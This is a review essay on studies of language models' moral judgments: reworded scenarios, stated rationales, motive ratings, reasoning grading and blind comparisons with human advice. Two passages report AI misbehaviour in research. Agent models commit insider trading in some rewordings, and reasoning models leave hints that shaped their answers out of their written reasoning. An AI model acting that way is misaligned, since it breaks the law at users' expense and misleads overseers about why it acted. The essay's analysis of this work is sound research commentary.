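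People can misread reworded scenarios too. One edit changed helping a man in a wheelchair "cross a busy intersection" to helping him "into a busy intersection". People still rated it 1.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.67, so many of them probably read it as helping him cross. Another edit changed campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners to campaigning to release "rightfully" convicted ones. The average rating fell from 2.60 to -1.35, but the standard deviation was 2.93, the highest in the study. Some raters may favour releasing prisoners in general, and others may have misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully".

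### Testing the inference

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording and not from similar meaning. Strange items are an obvious objection to this, because a model might respond sensibly to ordinary edits and only differ from people on aliens. The published ratings allow a check for GPT-4o mini. Ten items seem especially strange:

- the aliens
- an elderly mosquito shut out of an elevator
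- enemy troops who are laid off
- a pizza removed from a corpse
- a pony lashed with a blade of grass
- a neighbour's dog that needs painting
- a tree rescued from a kitten
- a shaken doll
- a leg shaved in sympathy with a cancer patient
- money shielded from falling debris

Without those ten items, people's ratings shifted by 2.1 points on average and the model's by 0.4. Another reader might choose a slightly different ten, but the gap between these shifts is too large for that to matter much. The model's correlation with people on the remaining 20 items is 0.52, almost the same as on all 30. GPT-4o mini rated running on a marathon course to win at -3.90, slightly worse than taking a shortcut to win.

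A second objection is that the raters disagreed. People's average ratings of the edited scenarios were mostly close to zero and their individual ratings varied a lot, which lowers the human ceiling. How much it falls depends on whether the model has to match individual ratings or averages. If about 187 people rated each version, the averages have a standard error of about 0.16, and a perfect predictor of them could reach a correlation of about 0.99, so noise in the averages would explain almost none of the drop to between 0.46 and 0.64.

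Matching a single person is a much lower standard. The formula given earlier for a model with random errors also gives a person's expected correlation with the average ratings, if the error is the typical standard deviation among people rating the same scenario. For the original scenarios, the averages have a standard deviation of about 2.9 and the error is about 1.6, which gives a correlation of 0.88. For the reworded scenarios, the figures are about 1.3 and 2.25, which gives 0.50. (Both correlations are probably a little low, because someone who rates everything harshly adds to the error without lowering their own correlation.) So the models predicted average opinion better than a typical individual on the original scenarios and about as well as one on the reworded scenarios. That is a large fall, but a researcher who saw only the second result could describe the models as about as good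 as a person.

In all 30 pairs, the edit also moved people's average rating towards the middle of the scale. The average crossed zero in eight pairs for people and in none for GPT-4o mini. A model that rated every unusual sentence closer to neutral, without working out what it meant, would therefore have shifted as people did on most pairs. No edit turned a mild act into a serious wrong, which is the kind of change a moderator or adviser most needs a model to detect.

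### Llama, Centaur and statistical significance

The two Llama-based models differ less clearly from people than the GPT models do. Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings of the two versions were more alike than people's were (third column of the table). This was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. For Llama and Centaur, the differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests ($p = 0.28$ and $p = 0.12$).

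That result is weak evidence that Llama responds as people do, because 30 scenarios are too few to reliably distinguish 0.54 from 0.80. A second analysis did find a difference, using a fitted line to predict each edited scenario's rating from the rating of its original. For people the slope is only about 0.24, because their ratings of the originals are a poor guide to their ratings of the edited versions. A rater that ignored the edits would have a slope of 1. Separate lines for people and Llama fitted the data significantly better than one shared line ($p = 0.007$), and so did separate lines for people and Centaur ($p = 0.003$). The average shift was also about one point smaller for Llama (1.18) than for people (2.20), a difference of about three standard errors.

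The most reasonable reading is that the edits mostly didn't affect GPT-4o mini's verdicts, while Llama's verdicts responded to some edits, but too little or in the wrong places. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that language models follow wording. The researchers' theoretical argument for such a rule is that models take in text as sequences of tokens, so they should generalise only to similar sequences. But a network can learn to treat two similar sequences very differently if doing so helps it predict what comes next, and the text that follows a shave differs from the text that follows a humiliation. The researchers also note that failures on negations and opposites, the classic examples, have become less frequent with larger models.

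The ranking of the four models doesn't show the effect of scale. Schröder and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini as the strongest overall, based on a public leaderboard of people's preferences, yet its ratings changed least. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its two models, and the other two are the same network before and after fine-tuning. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, though Centaur's journal paper came out later. The GPT models were cheap versions for their time.

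### Wording and meaning in other tests

Edits vary in how many words they change and whether they change the meaning. Some combinations distinguish between the two explanations better than others.

| Edit | A model that follows wording | A model that follows meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Few words change, same meaning | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Few words change, new meaning | Same verdict | New verdict, if the change matters morally |
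| Most words change, same meaning | Verdict may change | Same verdict |

Stable verdicts under trivial edits are therefore uninformative. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, surface edits to Reddit posts changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the 8.3% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling a post from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Part of that effect could be a response to meaning rather than wording, because a change of narrator also gives the model information about who is asking.

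*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to the last row. It places models in the role of agents that can commit insider trading and rewrites the surrounding text in nine ways, such as changing the tool names or sentence structure. Across the versions, behaviour varied by 70.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters). Changing the stock or the manager's name had a weak effect, while rewriting the sentences had a strong one. The effect tended to grow with the number of changed tokens, as the wording explanation predicts. However, some models never committed the violation in any version, either because they may have a robust disposition against insider trading or because they may have been trained on the published scenario that the paper adapted. The paper also measures actions rather than verdicts, and a model could call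 insider trading wrong in every version and still do it in some.

Kilov and colleagues mention an older result that also fits the last row. In 2022, Albrecht and others changed the verdicts of models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets by rewording scenarios without changing their moral content.

### Centaur's claim to generality

Centaur was the most interesting model in the study because its developers built it to predict human behaviour. *Centaur* (2024) reports that the model predicted people's choices better than both the original Llama and specialised psychological models, including in experiments outside its training data. One of these experiments had a new cover story, and another, called Maggie's farm, had three options where similar training experiments had two.

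Fine-tuning made no visible difference on the moral scenarios. Centaur's correlation with people on the edited versions was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for plain Llama. One likely reason is that learning how people choose between gambles with unknown payoffs teaches a model little about how they judge moral scenarios. The measures also differ, since the developers scored the probability Centaur gave to individual choices, while the moral test used averages.

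Other critics, Liu and Ding (2025), argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they altered multiple-choice questions from its training to carry the instruction "Please choose option A", which a model that understood it would follow. Ding compares Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for an exam. Such a student can score well without understanding the material if the test questions allow the same tricks as the practice questions. The same problem affects the 30 original scenarios, which come from published papers.

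*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur is not a general theory of the mind because all 160 experiments give it the same task, continuing a story, and only the story differs. The paper accepts that such models may predict behaviour more and more accurately. For someone who only wants to know how closely a model matches people's moral ratings, this conceptual objection matters less than the correlation of 0.61.

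### Newer models and newly written scenarios

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on current frontier models, a replication with new participants, or a detailed rebuttal. Dillion and colleagues' 2026 paper, which uses 72 reworded scenarios, is the closest follow-up, but its newest models are from 2025. No two of them differ only in size, so the paper can't show how sensitivity to meaning changes with scale.

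Other researchers have written new scenarios instead of editing old ones. Kilov and colleagues first had people compare model and human answers to 12 published vignettes. Every model did at least as well as members of the public on all five questions, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each vignette. Four models were significantly better at identifying the morally relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, with about a 58% chance of beating the human answer. Several models did worse than people on the new scenarios, but those scenarios were both unfamiliar and full of irrelevant facts, so the result doesn't show which of the two hurt the models. The study tested six models, all from 2024 and early 2025.

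Newer models have done well on unseen scenarios that are more conventional. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026) used an unpublished test of 11 scenarios about professional boundaries, such as a doctor's relationships with patients. Four professors of medical ethics had settled the best and worst answers. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 21. Memorised answers can't explain these results, but knowledge of published professional guidance could. Sokol counts that knowledge among the models' advantages. With only 22 points available, a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 87%. Sokol dropped at least one scenario because the professors disagreed about it, so the test favours clear cases.

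*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used newly written pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words. On the 242 pairs where at least four annotators agreed, three language models picked the annotators' better option in 238 to 242 cases. This is evidence against the idea that language models in general can't distinguish similarly worded scenarios. But choosing between two options is easier than rating one alone, because the comparison draws attention to the edited words, and the agreement filter again removed contested cases. The paper also examined the internal activity of 14 models. It found that some neurons that had seemed to respond specifically to moral standards responded more to the subject matter of the moral pairs than to the standard.

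Madur also wrote new scenarios, though many retell famous dilemmas, such as the footbridge and transplant cases. Ten of the scenarios appear in two wordings. They have no human verdicts, so they can only show whether a model is consistent, not whether its verdicts change when people's do.

### A decisive version of the test

A stronger test would start with new scenarios that make ordinary sense. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* suggests that these can be written quickly. In that study, a language model generated vignettes of moral violations, and 39 participants, mostly doctoral students, rated them about as severely as the published vignettes they imitated (3.31 and 3.45 on average). The participants were not typical of the public, and another model's sentences might be unusually easy for a model to judge, so people should at least edit the items. Human verdicts could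 also come from public vote counts. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reprints the results of an online trolley game whose variants differ by a few words, such as five people who are asleep or five lobsters. Some variants have more than eight million votes. But they are jokes, and they have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them.

The small edits should move people's ratings in both directions, and some should make a harmless act seriously wrong. Each scenario also needs a full rewrite that keeps its meaning. A model that responds to wording rather than meaning would rate a scenario about the same after a small edit but differently after a full rewrite, while a model whose ratings rarely change would rate it about the same in both cases. Comparing a model's shift on each pair with people's shift would be more informative than comparing the two sets of ratings, because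 it removes most of the credit a model gets for sorting familiar acts into good and bad.

Researchers would also have to measure the human ceiling on the edited items, using the split-half calculation described earlier, and report how well individual raters do. A short question about what happened in the scenario would identify raters who missed the edit. Without that question, some of a model's apparent errors would come from raters who misread "into" as "across".

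Testing the effect of scale requires several sizes of one model family released together. Llama 3.1 is public in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so researchers could use it to extend Schröder and colleagues' result to smaller and larger models, then repeat the comparison on a current family with reasoning mode on and off. Thirty scenarios would be too few. If the larger model's correlation with people on the edited items were 0.75 and the smaller one's 0.60, and their errors were unrelated, a study would need about 200 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

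## Matching verdicts, different reasons

Rewording a scenario shows whether a model's verdict changes when people's verdicts do. Researchers can also ask people and models for a rationale, their stated reason for a verdict. Two judges may both say a man was wrong to stay home after promising to help a friend move house, one because he broke a promise and the other because he was disrespectful. If he had promised nothing and ignored the friend's message asking for help, the judge who cited the promise might no longer call him wrong, while the other still would.

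### Choosing from one list of principles

In Machidon and colleagues' study, the best models matched the majority label about as often as annotators matched one another. The researchers also collected rationales for the same ETHICS scenarios. When annotators or models judged a commonsense scenario morally wrong, they selected one or more of ten principles as reasons: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. The list goes back to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties that can conflict.

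The researchers measured how similar two sets of ticks are with the Jaccard overlap, the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the house move example, suppose one annotator ticks promises and doing good, another ticks only promises, and a model ticks doing good, respect and harm. All three call the act wrong. The two annotators have an overlap of 1/2. The first annotator and the model share one principle out of four, so their overlap is 1/4. The second annotator and the model share none, so their overlap is zero.

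The table gives the average overlap for principles and the agreement rate for questions with a single answer. The proprietary models are Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the open ones are the Gemma and GaMS models.

| Rationale | Two annotators | Two proprietary models | Two open models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
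| Principles, deontology (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong with the excuse, deontology (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason for the verdict, justice (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

An overlap of 0.35 is about what two judges get if each ticks two principles and they share one. Two people reach only 0.42, so most of the gap between 0.35 and perfect overlap is ordinary disagreement about reasons. The last column seems to pool all seven models, so the proprietary ones may be closer to people than the pooled figures are.

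People and models overlap least on the deontology principles, and Machidon and colleagues read this as the strongest divergence. But people overlap with one another by only 0.265 there, so a model is nearly as close to an annotator as another annotator is. The difference between human-human and human-model overlap is larger for the commonsense principles and for the question about excuses.

The proprietary models overlap with one another much more than people do, so agreement among three models on a rationale is weak evidence that people would give it too.

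### What models cite too often and too rarely

On commonsense scenarios, annotators and both groups of models cited avoiding harm most often. It made up 41.3% of annotators' selections, 34.7% of the proprietary models' and 37.7% of the open models'. The proprietary models cited respect more often than annotators did (25.7% compared with 18.4%), and promises and truthfulness less often. On deontology scenarios, annotators cited keeping promises most often, at 26.9%. Models cited it much less, and cited harm, respect and justice more.

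These are shares of all ticks, so they partly depend on how many principles each judge picks. If a person always ticked harm alone and a model always ticked harm and respect, harm's share would be 100% for the person and 50% for the model, although both cited it every time. A lower share for harm therefore doesn't show that models overlooked it. The models' lower share for promises on deontology scenarios is harder to explain this way, because promises were people's top choice there.

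For the deontology scenarios, people and models also chose what was wrong or right with an excuse. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the proprietary models and 55.8% for the open ones). In one scenario, someone asks a driver whether he should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it morally wrong.

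The models' answer is defensible here, since the excuse does describe a theft and the form allowed only one answer. Another scenario is better evidence of a real difference. Someone who should walk the dog soon says there is no need because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators labeled this excuse irrelevant. Several models labeled it morally wrong, although there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog.

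For justice, annotators chose "deserved" for 52.0% of their reasons and "not deserved" for 37.3%, while the proprietary models chose the two almost equally, at 44.0% and 46.0%. A judge who finds a claim reasonable will usually say that the person deserves it, so this difference mainly shows that the models accepted fewer claims.

Verdict agreement was a poor guide to how closely a model's reasons resembled people's. Gemini matched the majority label almost as often as Claude, but its mix of rationales was considerably further from people's. The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger GaMS model's rationales were much closer to people's than the smaller one's, even though both scored the same on verdicts. But the smaller Gemma's rationales were also relatively close, despite its lower verdict score.

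### Why a physician reported a colleague

Annotators who select principles identify what makes an act wrong, but people also judge why someone acted. A model can match people's opinion of a person without matching their view of that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about two physicians. Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

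The human ratings came from two published samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version, rated Dr Bauer on 16 traits such as honesty and loyalty, and rated how much Dr Bauer had wanted to do the right thing, to help others, to gain an advantage and to harm others. All ratings ran from 1 to 6. Five models answered the same questions 200 times for each version. The instructions told them to answer as a person of similar age and gender from Germany would, so the study tests how well they predict the public's ratings.

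The models ranked the versions of Dr Bauer's story by character in nearly the same order as people did. In the smaller sample, people rated Dr Bauer's character highest for telling the hospital, followed by telling the authorities, telling the newspaper and staying silent. Three models gave the same order, and the other two swapped a pair of versions that they rated within 0.03 points of each other. The table shows how much the average ratings differed between silence and any kind of disclosure.

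| Rating | People (sample of 125) | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | -0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -0.31 | -1.06 | -0.73 | -2.76 | -3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | -0.20 | -0.15 | +0.49 | -0.38 |

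People thought that a physician who reported the fraud was acting from duty, but was no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent. Every model thought the physician who reported it had a stronger wish to help. People's ratings of that wish changed by -0.01, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, and even the smallest change in a model's ratings falls outside that range. The averages from the larger sample imply a change of about -0.08, so the result is unlikely to be specific to the 125 people in the smaller one.

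The difference was greatest in the newspaper version, where people in the smaller sample rated Dr Bauer's hostility at 3.68 and the models' ratings ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer also rated the physician's character lower, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This comparison is less certain because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can weaken such links.

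Rescaling can't fix the gap on helping, since no simple formula would reduce the models' large shifts to zero and also keep the differences in their ratings between the versions. Llama 3.1, the smallest model, came closest to people on this motive. In the comparison with the smaller sample, it was the only model that, like people, rated the wish to help lower for going to the newspaper (3.04) than for silence (3.77). Its average shift was small, but its ratings rose a lot for telling the hospital (5.27) and the authorities (4.96), where people's ratings rose by less than 0.3 points.

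Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analyses and used a single story, so other cases of whistleblowing could give different results. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who uses models in place of survey participants. A researcher who checked only the character ratings would accept the models as substitutes and wrongly conclude that the public sees whistleblowers as kind.

### Grading the reasoning and ignoring the verdict

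These comparisons treat people's rationales as the reference. *MoReBench* (2025) instead tests whether a model's reasoning meets standards set by experts, whatever the model's verdict. The researchers recruited 53 people trained in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from -3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another expert edited the list, and the research team reviewed it. This produced 23,018 criteria. The researchers told the experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without relying on any particular moral theory.

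In one dilemma, a research expedition is near a Himalayan summit when Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Reasoning gets +3 for considering that others may be in danger if the strongest climber is ill, +2 for considering the possible loss of grant money, and -3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague. A clear conclusion gets +3, whether it is to climb on or turn back.

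The score is essentially the weighted share of criteria that the reasoning satisfies. Reasoning satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. Suppose a model mentions the danger to the others, omits the grant money and doesn't suggest abandoning Alex. On these three criteria it scores $(3+3)/(3+2+3) = 75\%$.

A second model, GPT-OSS 120B, graded the answers, and its F1 score against human graders was at least 0.76 for every group of answers the researchers checked. Experts also wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, so the criteria don't noticeably favour one verdict.

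The researchers mainly graded the text that models write before answering. Larger models did not consistently reason better by this measure. The table shows which model in each family scored highest.

| Family | Ordinary score | Score corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | middle | largest |
| Gemini 2.5 (three sizes) | middle | not the largest |
| Claude 4 (two sizes) | smaller | larger |
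| GPT-OSS (two sizes) | smaller | larger |
| Qwen3 (two sizes) | smaller | larger |

The researchers suggest that small models have to write out steps that large models can carry out internally, and that longer text satisfies more criteria. Their correction multiplies each score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters, so a model that writes twice as much has its score halved. This probably overcorrects, because twice as much text rarely satisfies twice as many criteria. The ordinary score favours longer answers and the corrected score favours shorter ones, so neither ranking is good evidence of which model size reasons better.

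The reasoning of proprietary models is also harder to assess, because their developers usually show only a summary of it. The open models avoid this problem. On criteria about weighing considerations against one another, GPT-OSS satisfied 54.5% at 20 billion parameters and 47.0% at 120 billion, while Qwen3 satisfied 64.7% at 30 billion and 65.1% at 235 billion.

On average, the 14 models' text met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations. Scores had no clear correlation with results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. *MoReBench* has no scores for ordinary people, so it can't show whether larger models reason more like the public.

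### Consequences, duties and capability

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* sorts models' reasons by the moral theory they resemble. The researchers wrote 640 dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, such as whether to save a doctor or a criminal, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the reasons models gave. They counted eight kinds of reason as consequentialist, such as saving more lives or saving the person with more years left, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

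Each answer gets a score

$$\frac{C - D}{C + D + O}$$

where $C$, $D$ and $O$ are the weighted numbers of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons. The most prominent reason has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, and so on. An answer that puts the number of lives first and equality second scores $(1 - 0.5)/1.5 \approx 0.33$. The scale runs from -1 (entirely deontological) to 1 (entirely consequentialist).

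The researchers measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across all dilemmas, the correlation between MMLU performance and the score was -0.23, which was not significant. But more capable models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size (a correlation of -0.63) and more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger (0.43).

More capable models may be better at noticing which considerations apply. Either choice between one girl and one elderly woman saves one life, so a model that has read the dilemma properly has to cite something other than numbers, and developers train models to treat people equally. The study has no human rationales for comparison, so the trends don't show that more capable models reason more like people. The two categories are also rough. The researchers acknowledge that a consequentialist could protect the vulnerable because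 they suffer more.

The order of reasons and decision also mattered. When models gave their reasons before deciding, the average score was 0.05 and they saved the larger group 79% of the time. When they decided first, the score rose to 0.23 but they saved the larger group only 64% of the time. Models that had already decided therefore talked more about consequences but saved the larger group less often. This looks like justification after the fact, but it doesn't prove it, because "the doctor will help others later" also counts as a consequentialist reason and can favour the smaller group.

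Reasons given before the decision also correlated more strongly with the share of decisions that saved the larger group. The researchers conclude that these reasons reveal more about how a model decides. That is plausible, but the correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that the reason in any single answer led to the decision.

### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions from these tests can vary with the task and the model.

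One test is to plant a cue and check whether the model mentions using it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues but left them out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. A model could likewise leave out whatever made it prefer the doctor to the criminal.

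Another test checks whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations generally help, but that the gain was smallest on Moral Machine dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. Inconsistency may explain part of the small gain, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently each time, even if its explanations are faithful. Across the datasets, about 15% of the explanations from two very small models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 7% for the leading models. This suggests that explanations become more reliable with scale, although the two groups differ in much more than size.

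Comparing a stated reason with the choice it accompanies gives weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* sorted models' reasons into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It found the largest mismatches between reasons and choices in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS 120B and the smallest in two large reasoning models. But Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently. So a high-stage reason for a supposedly low-stage choice is not necessarily a contradiction.

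People's stated reasons have the same weakness. Psychologists have found that people confidently cite reasons that had no influence on them, and that some still condemn an act after conceding that none of their reasons applies. An annotator who ticks "keeping promises" may have reacted to something else in the story. The overlap of 0.420 between annotators could therefore understate their agreement if they responded to the same features but labelled them differently, or overstate it if they picked the same familiar label for different reactions.

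Differences between people's and models' reasons still matter, partly because users read the reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they wronged a friend gets an explanation along with the verdict, and people often prefer moral explanations written by a model. If models tend to describe broken promises as disrespect, a user may apologise for being rude when the friend is upset about being let down.

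Researchers could also use the reasons to look for disagreement about verdicts. In the example of the house move, the annotators cited the promise and the model cited respect. Researchers could give both the version in which the man promised nothing and ignored the friend's message. If the annotators acquit him and the model doesn't, the different reasons have led to different verdicts. If the model acquits him too, its original verdict may have depended on the promise, even though it cited respect.

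## Blind comparisons of model and human moral answers

Some researchers show people moral answers written by models and by other people, without saying which are which, and ask which are better. These comparisons seem relevant to the imitation objection. If a model only reproduced average opinion, readers should find its answers about as good as anyone's. If they prefer its answers to those of ordinary people or experts, that would suggest the model does more than copy.

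Winning more agreement than a typical person is not enough to show that a model has good moral judgment, because a pure imitator that always gives the majority verdict would do the same. If 70% of people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, 70% will agree with the imitator, but on average only 58% will agree with a randomly chosen person. The comparison is better evidence of judgment if both answers give the same verdict, or if the human answers come from people who reason unusually well.

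### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong, and asked GPT-4 the same question. Five of the acts were serious, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act, while the researchers used GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs on ten qualities, choosing one answer or "no preference" each time. Only seven of them suspected that a machine had written some of the answers.

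The table converts the average scores for eight of the qualities into the share of choices that went to GPT-4, counting "no preference" as half a choice for each side.

| Quality | Share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 65% |
| More rational | 62% |
| Reader agrees with it more | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 58% |
| More virtuous | 56% |
| Fairer | 56% |
| Written by a better person | 55% |
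| More compassionate | 50% |

Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect ($r = 0.64$). They calculated $r$ by dividing a test statistic by the square root of the number of participants, so it mostly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 rather than by how much. About 57% of the median participant's choices favored GPT-4.

Few people would defend an armed robbery, so the two answers probably gave the same verdict on most of the serious acts. Readers preferred GPT-4 more strongly on those acts than on the breaches of convention, so a better match with readers' verdicts is unlikely to explain the whole preference. But explaining why robbery is wrong takes little moral skill, so the quality of the writing may have had more influence on which answer readers preferred.

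### Harder dilemmas and suspected machines

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, used 60 scenarios, some serious dilemmas and others trivial choices such as when to buy a computer. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 gave a yes-or-no verdict on each, with a justification. Then 230 other people each judged about 46 of the answers. They guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, with a five-cent bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The raters knew that some answers came from a machine, so the study was only partly blind.

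The published version, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), reports the differences in agreement as Cohen's $d$, the gap in standard deviations. Raters agreed more with people on the trivial choices ($d = 0.58$) and more with the models on "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent directly harms someone ($d = 0.49$). They showed no clear preference on dilemmas with less direct harm, such as diverting a trolley.

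The preference on personal dilemmas was clear for text-davinci-003 ($d = 0.67$) but not for the older text-davinci-002 ($d = 0.31$). If ratings varied about equally in the two groups, the models differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of improvement across versions.

The majority effect could explain much of this preference. The preprint said the models were much more willing than people to sacrifice someone for the greater good in personal dilemmas, but the published version corrects this and reports that text-davinci-003 was less willing. Raters also tended to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", and to agree with answers that mentioned "murder". If a model refuses nearly every such sacrifice, most raters will agree with it more often than with a mixed group of people, whatever the quality of its reasons. Garcia and colleagues average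 agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification into one score, so their results can't separate the two. Comparing only answers with the same verdict would show whether raters also prefer the model's justifications.

Raters also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, by 0.31 to 0.67 standard deviations depending on the type of scenario. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, possibly a form of in-group favouritism. But the raters formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. To test whether the belief lowers agreement, researchers have to randomly assign which raters are told the source.

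### A newspaper ethicist as the comparison

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another part of the study, people preferred the model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

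Scientific American quotes the researchers' claim that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. Some of the columns were also published before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have seen Appiah's answers.

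Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that it would imitate his style. The judges in their pilot study were ordinary participants, MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, and GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference well within the margin of error. Others chose the more useful of two answers and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

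The main study randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert 27.4% of the time. The second group read advice from both, with the sources named, and preferred the AI's advice 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without the sources named and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

A comparison of the last two groups shows that knowing the source lowered the model's result by about seven points. This supports the view that people mark down moral answers because a machine wrote them. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question also changed. People who had seen the advice were asked which answer was more useful, not which adviser they would prefer.

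### How large the preference is

The table gives the share of blind choices that went to the model. The figure for Aharoni and colleagues is the median converted above, and the figure for Kilov and colleagues comes from the largest model advantage over people that they estimated.

| Study | Human answers | Judges | Share for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Best of 68 undergraduates | 286 US adults | 57% |
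| Kilov and colleagues | Best of several members of the public | 590 people online | up to 58% |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | Appiah | Ordinary participants | 60% |
| | Appiah | MBA students | 51% |
| | Appiah | Academics and clergy | 56% |
| Meincke and colleagues, main study | Appiah | 212 people online | 54% |

All of these preferences are modest. In the main study by Meincke and colleagues, people's choices also varied a lot from one dilemma to the next. With only 20 dilemmas, the 54% figure has a margin of about seven points either way as an estimate for the column's questions in general, so it is consistent with no preference.

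GPT-4 did about as well against a philosophy professor as against selected undergraduates, which is surprising if blind choices measure the quality of moral thinking. The undergraduates may have had an easier task, on which a professor could have done little better. Or readers may respond mainly to something other than depth, such as clear writing.

Another weakness of the comparison with Appiah is that he is one person. He writes for newspaper readers, some of whom reject his views, and another philosopher might do better or worse with the same judges. Dillion's team and Meincke's both used his column, so their results aren't independent evidence about experts in general. A stronger test would collect answers from ten or more philosophers on each dilemma and rank the model's answer among them.

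### Length, fluency and tone

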